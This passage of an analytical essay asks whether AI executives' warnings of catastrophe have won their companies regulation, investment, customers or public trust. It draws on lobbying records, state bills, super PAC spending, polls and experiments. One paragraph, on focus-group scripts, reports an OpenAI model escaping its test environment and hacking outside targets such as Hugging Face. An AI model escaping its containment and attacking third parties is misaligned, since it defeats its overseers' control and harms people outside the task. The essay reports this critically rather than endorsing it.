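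OpenAI spent relatively little on lobbying to get this attention. It disclosed about $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, when Meta spent more than $24 million. Talk of danger may have helped OpenAI gain access to policymakers in 2023, but it would probably have gained most of that access anyway, because ChatGPT was then the most talked-about product in the world.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

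While Altman was publicly calling for rules, TIME's Billy Perrigo obtained documents from the European Commission about OpenAI's private lobbying. His article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), describes a paper that the company sent in September 2022 to officials working on the AI Act. A draft of the Act put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and some lawmakers wanted to include general-purpose models such as GPT-3. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 by itself was "not a high-risk system", though people could use it in high-risk ways. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left general-purpose models out of the high-risk category and gave them a separate, shorter list of duties.

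Critics have good reason to quote these documents. OpenAI asked for rules on future models and resisted rules on the one it was selling. But it resisted them by reassuring officials, so the episode is poor evidence that danger stories bring favorable laws. (Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, and took it back within days.)

Kayser-Bril, writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks talk of extinction was a distraction that pushed discrimination and deepfakes off the agenda in Europe. His evidence is that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech, praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and afterward pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

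Warnings about extinction did not keep present harms out of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The act bans social scoring by governments and companies, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and most uses of emotion-reading software in workplaces and schools. It also requires labels on deepfakes. Of its 113 articles, 44 concern high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, grades students or helps decide who gets credit. Six concern general-purpose models. The makers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and a passage in the preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers later added them to the rules on present harms, and they apply to the companies that had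 been warning about AI's dangers.

People who dismissed the risk of extinction lobbied hardest against those additions. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for large models with codes of conduct. Mistral, whose chief executive says he doesn't believe in AGI, had lobbied for lighter regulation with the help of a former French digital minister.

Kayser-Bril is more accurate about what happened later, though it took more than two years, not the "few months" he gives. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the final version postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, so OpenAI must already assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, while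 the maker of a biased hiring program has more time. Kayser-Bril objects to this order of priorities. But the Commission defended the delay by citing the cost for European business and the lack of finished technical standards, and it's hard to see how fear of extinction would have persuaded anyone to regulate hiring software less strictly.

### Two bills in California

California gave the companies a chance to support binding rules about catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down any model they still controlled, and pay for outside audits. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

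OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive talent out of California and that the federal government should set safety rules. Anthropic first asked for changes. It wanted to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. Musk supported the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies signed a letter in favor, some of them contradicting their employers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

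Judged by the capture test, SB 1047 fits poorly with the accusation that OpenAI used fear to hobble competitors. The bill's $100 million threshold exempted start-ups, although some feared that they would lose the free models they built on. Among the large companies, it would have burdened OpenAI about as much as Google, and Meta most, because Meta couldn't control a model once people had downloaded it. If the accusation were true, OpenAI should have wanted something close to this bill, but it helped to kill it. Its leaders may have judged that the risk of lawsuits outweighed any advantage over Meta, which is how companies in most industries think about regulation.

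A company can gain from a rule by getting lawmakers to require what it already does. Anthropic had already published a policy on when it would hold back dangerous models, so a law requiring everyone to have one would have cost it little extra. But any advantage was small, because Google and OpenAI had similar policies and SB 1047 would also have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits it didn't otherwise face.

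Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It drops the earlier bill's audits and liability for disasters. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal rules. Trade groups whose members include Google lobbied against it, and Meta called it a positive step after it became law.

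### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Many in the industry wanted to stop states from passing such laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules, and that spring the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times as too blunt, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order directing officials to challenge state laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as delivering "a key priority of the industry" against the wishes of most voters and of his own party in Congress.

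Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his bill on AI transparency. He kept talking about AI safety in his campaign for the state senate, and he won.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture during this fight. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was deeply afraid of what the company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

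Amodei answered a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53 exempted any company with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said the company preferred a single national standard with real requirements. He also pointed to its work for the Defense Department as evidence that it could cooperate with the administration.

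Amodei has the stronger argument on SB 53. The bill costs start-ups almost nothing, and it costs Anthropic and OpenAI about the same. If Anthropic gains an advantage, it is over companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue, like the one in the example above, and publishing a safety policy won't ruin them.

Sacks has a better case about the number of state laws. Fifty slightly different sets of rules favor the companies that can afford the most lawyers, even if each set is reasonable. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and on software that makes decisions about people. Legislators don't need to fear extinction to regulate those, and a parent who has read about a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide can prompt a chatbot bill without Anthropic's help.

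Sacks, a venture capitalist, has interests of his own, because investors in AI companies generally lose from regulation. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at his firm are among the directors of a campaign group called Innovation Council Action. By the standard he applies to Anthropic, people should also ask who benefits from his warning about regulatory capture.

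### The race with China

The most successful story about AI danger in Washington is about China. Its proponents argue that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will have a decisive military and economic advantage, so the United States must not let China win. Like people who warn of extinction, they assume that AI will be enormously powerful, but they treat this as a reason to help AI companies. They say the companies need electricity, chips and freedom from state laws, and that anyone who slows them down is helping Beijing.

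Trump makes the argument about beating China most bluntly. In September 2026, when AI executives called for a slowdown and federal legislation, he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the post and calls his position terrible policy. Altman warned against slowing AI down at a 2025 hearing on how to beat China. Amodei also uses the language of a race and wants stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China. After a White House meeting in September, he said that companies and government had to work together to "win safely".

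The argument deserves to be taken seriously because China's best models are only months behind, an authoritarian government could misuse powerful AI, and a rule that binds only American companies wouldn't stop a Chinese one from causing an accident. But it also depends on the claims that the race has a finish line, after which the loser can't catch up, and that safety rules would slow the United States by more than its lead. People who make the argument rarely defend either claim. Testing a model for a few weeks before release might use up some of that lead, but publishing a safety policy wouldn't, so the argument has little force against a law like SB 53.

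The argument that America must win the AI race also doesn't address dangers that exist whoever builds the technology, such as the possibility that a system might escape its makers' control. Governments can sometimes deal with such dangers together, and the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump told reporters he hadn't wanted to do more, saying, "Why would I want to do anything?"

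Export controls divide the industry, but almost everyone in it benefits from opposition to state laws. Warnings about China persuade governments to spend money on AI, as Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan did in the 1980s. Warnings about AI itself have seldom had that effect.

### Dinners, pledges and contracts

The government invites technology executives whether or not they warn of extinction. In September 2025 Trump hosted a dinner for technology leaders that the White House called "extraordinary" in *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 companies met officials that December to coordinate on using AI in government science. In August 2026 the administration went over a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and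 others, then wouldn't publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. This kind of access is more valuable, because a company that knows how officials will test its models can prepare for the tests. Without the published framework, outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good.

The largest gathering took place at the White House on September 29, 2026, when the executives' warnings were at their height. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft among the guests. Jensen Huang, who sells AI chips and plays down the danger of AI, sat to the president's right. Huang and Sacks had advised Trump to let the industry develop AI freely, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation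 at tech leaders meet* (2026). ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported that the president rejected any global attempt to regulate AI.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that day. They agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to hire an independent auditor to check them, and to have a committee of each company's board review the results. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no means of enforcement, as Duball notes, but it says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

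Amodei and Altman did not get the federal legislation they had asked for. The companies promised to police themselves instead, which was the outcome Huang and Zuckerberg preferred. Someone who believed that the companies had frightened the public to get soft rules might still see this as success. Amodei said afterward that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is similar. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A pledge this loose can't meet the test for capture because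 it raises nobody's costs, but it does let a company look responsible at almost no expense.

Government contracts have depended more on a company's usefulness and obedience than on its warnings about AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, although the companies publicly disagreed about most safety questions. The following February Anthropic, the company most associated with fear of AI, refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, restrictions it had justified by AI's dangers. Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

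| Episode | What the companies told officials | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022 to 2024 | OpenAI: GPT-3 is not high-risk | To stay out of the high-risk category | A separate, shorter list of duties |
| US Senate, 2023 | Altman: AI could do the world significant harm | Licenses for the most capable models | Praise and invitations, but no law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI: the bill would drive away talent | Defeat of the bill | A veto |
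| State laws, 2025 | OpenAI and others: state rules would help China catch up | A federal block on state laws | A refusal from Congress, then Trump's order |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic: powerful models need public safety rules | Passage of the bill | A law with modest duties |
| White House, September 2026 | Amodei and Altman: development should slow down | Federal legislation | A voluntary accord |

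So far, warnings of catastrophe have helped AI companies gain access to officials but have rarely won them the policies they asked for. Companies were most successful when they told officials that the danger was small, that a rule would eliminate jobs, or that China was close behind. The exception is SB 53, where Anthropic got a law that applies to Anthropic itself.

### $79 million in campaign money

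By 2026 the industry was spending on elections on both sides of the argument, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife together gave another $25 million. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, helped found it. A Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* said the network's goal was "to quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity. Brockman's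 donation to a group with that goal is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders thought fear of AI brought them political power.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, saying that it didn't want to sit on the sidelines (KERA News, 2026). The company ruled out spending that money on elections, but Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, even though it wants AI companies to be more open. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu finds that the two sides differ less than their attacks suggest. Both accept some guardrails, and they disagree most about whether federal law should override state laws.

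Leading the Future and Public First fought their biggest battle in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for large AI developers. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* had predicted that the industry would spend money to defeat Bores and Wiener, because the defeat of two well-known advocates of safety laws would warn everyone else. Molly White, who tracks the spending, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior congressman wouldn't have much effect on legislation, and that the super PACs were really sending a message to other candidates.

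Bores lost to Micah Lasher, although Public First, which supported Bores, outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation", so Leading the Future defeated its target but still ended up with a critic of the industry.

Voters often couldn't tell what the money was for. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement for a Republican, Chris Gober, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and cited his support for investing in technology to "defeat China", but never mentioned AI. A branch of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on it. Perhaps the group's strategists had found that AI was a losing subject.

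Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that by October the network had reported no new donations for a quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash among OpenAI staff, and another major backer reportedly regretted giving. The network had even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored a bill for an AI kill switch. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, recalls that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

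The networks spent most of their money in the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Senate race in South Carolina received the most of that money, with two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spending $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

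Democrats took both houses of Congress on November 3. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI did not decide most people's votes but that groups favoring safety "won big". Sataua's list of close races is more mixed. In Florida, a branch of Public First spent $857,426 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Most Republicans that either side supported lost, as one would expect in such a good year for Democrats even without AI money. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe win elections. Voters expressed their views on AI most clearly in local ballot measures on data centers, where they sided against the industry in 40 of 41. Those campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water and noise.

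### What the new Congress may do

The election could still give the executives the federal law they asked for. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign it. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her proposed FRONTIER Act to let states go further than federal law, and has added self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. California is considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

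Government approval of powerful models is close to the license that Altman proposed in 2023, but it does worse on the capture test now than it did then. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money, staff and products on the market than they had three years ago, and a challenger would have less to sell while it waited for approval. The speed limits that Amodei wants for self-improving AI raise the same problem. If every company must slow down equally, whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead, and Anthropic is ahead. It would also give up the most if its lead was about to grow. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage by having an independent body set the limits and by easing them for companies that trail the leaders. Anthropic's response to such a proposal would help show whether it wants the limits for the advantage they give it.

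The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would benefit nobody in the industry. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain warning signs, and pause the development of advanced models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) argues that the warning signs are broad enough to cover products already on sale. The bill hasn't passed and probably won't in that form, but its sponsors are taking the executives' warnings at face value. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress, and that ban would forbid what Anthropic told its investors it must do to keep up with its rivals.

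## How investors, customers and the public have responded

Sanders and Casar took the executives' warnings as a reason to outlaw the product, but a well-known joke by Matt Levine, who writes a finance newsletter for Bloomberg, suggests that the warnings attract investors. In the autumn of 2024 Levine called Altman the best in history at "business negging", after the slang term for putting someone down to make them more interested in you. In the joke, which Ingram quotes in *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, Altman got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation by saying that nobody should let it build its product, because the product would destroy humanity.

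The joke implies that investors take AI's danger as a sign that it will be profitable, much as Serazio thinks customers infer that a technology capable of causing extinction can handle office email. Guilford, a Reuters columnist, made a related point in *OpenAI's value on human destruction short circuits*, while OpenAI was raising money at about that price. He wrote that a single-minded capitalist could rationally accept some risk of wiping out humanity if the gains were large enough. By that reasoning, the valuation implied a promise of enormous gains, which he took as a sign of how hard the growth would be to achieve.

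Investors also can't escape extinction by avoiding a company's shares, as they can escape the losses from a ruinous lawsuit. A warning that AI may kill everyone therefore gives them little reason to pay less for the shares. This could explain why such warnings do little to put investors off, but it doesn't explain why they would raise the share price.

Levine's joke doesn't fit the timeline very well. By the autumn of 2024, Altman had largely stopped talking about extinction, and his essay that September was about abundance. Any alarming remarks of his that investors were responding to were therefore old ones.

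### Valuations that rose after a warning

The market value of the chip maker Nvidia first passed $1 trillion on May 30, 2023. Six days earlier, it had forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, about 50% more than analysts expected, because companies were rushing to buy its chips for AI. The Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction the day Nvidia passed $1 trillion, but the statement is very unlikely to have caused the rise. In October 2025 Nvidia, whose chief executive plays down the danger, became the first company worth $5 trillion.

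Anthropic is the best example of the theory that fear attracts money. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. In April it announced Mythos with a warning about the world's software, and in late May it closed a funding round at a $965 billion valuation, according to SoftwareSeni, a software firm's blog.

But Anthropic's revenue was soaring too. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that its annual recurring revenue, roughly what its current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a year, went from about $1 billion to $8 billion in a year. If investors had simply kept paying the same multiple of revenue, the company's value would have risen eightfold over that year without any warnings. (These figures are soft. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told Morningstar that neither company's method of counting would survive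 a proper audit.)

The Mythos announcement also combined a warning with news of a valuable new ability, finding flaws in software. Investors who paid more afterward may have been paying for that ability, and might have paid as much if Anthropic had announced it without the warning.

A wave of warnings without a product would be a better test. September 2026 came fairly close, since the warnings appeared mostly in essays, interviews and resignation posts. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a hostile account of the executives' motives, notes that AI stocks fell in those days. Investors also became less keen on OpenAI that autumn but rushed to buy into Anthropic. The two companies had given much the same warnings in the same months, so the warnings can't explain the difference. Morningstar's explanation is that people in the industry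 think Anthropic has built a larger and more durable business with corporate customers than OpenAI has.

Critics also point to June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for share offerings and, within days, warned about AI that designs its own successors. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), an AFP story, Gary Marcus says the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash against AI. He suggests the companies are trying to look responsible to a public that already dislikes them, whereas in Levine's account the danger excites investors. According to the same story, OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international body that could limit the growth of AI's capabilities, so it didn't invent the idea for the offering.

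Better evidence may come soon because Anthropic's shares now trade daily. A private company's share price changes only when it raises money or lets staff sell shares, perhaps a few times a year and after weeks of negotiation. With daily trading, economists can measure how far Anthropic's shares move in the hours after each new warning and subtract the movement in similar companies' shares.

Investors have reacted sharply to AI's effect on other businesses. In May 2023 Chegg, which sells homework help, lost almost half its market value in a day after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. Anthropic's new models have since worried shareholders in software companies. These investors didn't need to believe that AI would kill people, because they were reacting to lost customers or working products.

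### What sells AI to customers

Serazio studied seventy-odd AI commercials and found themes other than danger, which suggests that danger is probably not a good way to sell AI to ordinary people. He explains the themes he found as a response to AI's authenticity problem. The technology is artificial by definition, so advertisers must persuade people that it is acceptable for intimate things such as a eulogy. He had found something similar in his earlier work on social media, where YouTube and Instagram depended on presenting themselves as places for genuine self-expression.

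His study shows what advertisers think will persuade people, but it has no sales figures to test whether they are right. Advertisers are sometimes wrong. During the 2024 Summer Olympics, Google ran a commercial in which a father asks Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to a hurdler, then withdrew it from the broadcasts after viewers complained.

Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying it fears its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, but can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows how strange the AI companies' behavior is, but it also weakens the idea that the behavior is good marketing, since such a report would ruin Ford. Newport wants AI companies to act like normal consumer businesses, which explain the benefits of their products and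 justify the cost. The companies already explain the benefits in the commercials Serazio studied.

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks the AI industry's warnings are sincere and terrible for business. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) compares them to a sales pitch for a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks beautifully but leaves the whole family unable to work again and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. The range comes from estimates by Altman and Amodei. Smith thinks telling people that AI will make them economically useless is a worse mistake than warning of extinction, because a company that warns of extinction can at least say that its own version is safer and that regulation would help.

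An experiment on business customers supports his view about jobs. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2026), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025 and randomly assigned each to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarized research on how AI raises productivity, another summarized research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how likely they were to adopt AI in their teams or argue for it at work.

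The two-minute video about displaced workers lowered those intentions by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for its length. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. Those who saw the video also saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI. The productivity video made no significant difference on average, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI.

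The managers wanted AI less when it was presented as powerful enough to replace their staff, which counts against the idea that frightening claims about its power help sell it to business. But the study measured intentions rather than purchases, and the video was about jobs, not extinction. Most of the managers also weren't the people who sign the largest contracts. A chief executive hoping to cut the wage bill might want such a system more, as Blix and Glimmer would expect.

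Corporate buyers complain most publicly about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultants Bain, who concluded that after firms had invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". Altman told CNBC that concern about cost was the fairest criticism of AI so far. Even if fear of an all-powerful machine led these companies to buy AI, they still checked how much it had saved them.

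### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In September 2026 several critics revived the charge that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction because it distracts from the harm AI does now. Lennard, writing in The Intercept, is not much concerned with whether the executives believe what they say. She calls existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as schools were banning AI from classrooms and people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI generate press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin emphasizes selling more.

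Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about AI's existential risk distract people from its immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

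Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The extinction headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, though those ratings should have fallen if the distraction argument were right.

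The second study gave the critics some support. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than people who had read nothing. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies before collecting the data. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. After the researchers adjusted for this, the result just missed the threshold. They ran the third study partly to check their earlier findings in a larger sample. There, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

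In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. They thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader frightened by extinction stops caring about bias. But the paid volunteers read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterward, so the results can't show what years of coverage do. The researchers also didn't study newspapers or legislatures, where attention is scarcer than it is for individual readers. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

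An essay in Undark made another version of the argument, suggesting that executives talk about a hypothetical threat because it requires far less sacrifice than dealing with the immediate harms and costs of AI. Refuting that would take evidence about companies' budgets and staff rather than a survey of readers. Researchers could check, for instance, whether the companies that warn most about extinction spend less on protecting children who use their chatbots.

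Lennard's point about timing is easier to check, and the autumn's events weaken it. If the executives hoped their warnings in September would distract people from data centers, they had failed by November, when voters rejected data centers almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. Opposition might have been even stronger without the warnings, though probably not by much.

### Which warnings people find convincing

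*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers believe the danger is real, so they were not hoping for this result. However, their method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, which gives some support to Smith's advice that the companies should talk about terrorists instead of rogue machines, because people have seen terrorism.

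Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. So the public's interest in regulation seems to have risen because of a present harm, at a time when people would have been overlooking such harms if the distraction argument were right.

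Focus groups provide the nearest thing to a test of the executives' credibility. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In the first script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced this argument with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The new script persuaded far more people, and many were horrified.

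The firm also tried out a salvation story. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, long life, food and the economy, and they didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so these results are imprecise. It is still striking how little the executives' names added compared with the incident. People who heard about the incident were more worried about AI, but that doesn't mean they thought better of OpenAI.

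No experiment appears to have measured whether hearing an executive warn of catastrophe makes people trust his company more, which is the central question for any theory that these stories win trust. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly showing people a warning, a promise of cures or a neutral remark from Amodei, then asking how far they trust Anthropic and whether it should help write the rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies, perceived risk and support for regulation, but its data come from a single 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Such a survey can show whether people who trust the companies are more or less afraid, but not whether the trust or the fear came first.

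### Public opinion since 2023

Without an experiment, the best evidence on trust is how opinion has changed while the warnings continued. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

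| Percentage of American adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT (Gottfried and colleagues) | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | – | 59 | – | 59 |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | – | 62 | – | 67 |
| Aged 18 to 29 and think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |

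Overall distrust of the companies held steady at 59 percent, but the parties diverged. Republicans and Democrats distrusted the companies equally in 2024. By 2026 distrust had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats. Their views of the government shifted in the same directions, but by more. This suggests that Trump's return to the White House, and the executives' closeness to him, affected trust more than anything the companies said about extinction.

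Other polls look worse for the companies. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined and that most Americans had little or none. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 42 percent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. If the companies have been warning of catastrophe to win the public's trust, it hasn't worked. But trust might be even lower if they had kept quiet, since people tend to resent being lied to about danger.

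Distrust hasn't kept people from using the products. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33 percent of adults in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, though the wording of the question changed. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily personal use of AI rising from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use rose while opinions of AI grew more negative. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll from early 2026, even heavy users were more likely to be negative about AI's impact (34 percent) than positive (23 percent). Only 6 percent of adults told Pew they used Claude, made by the company best known for its warnings about AI.

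Fear of AI is widespread, but it doesn't seem to follow the executives' statements closely. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in various polls have said they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has changed little over the years.

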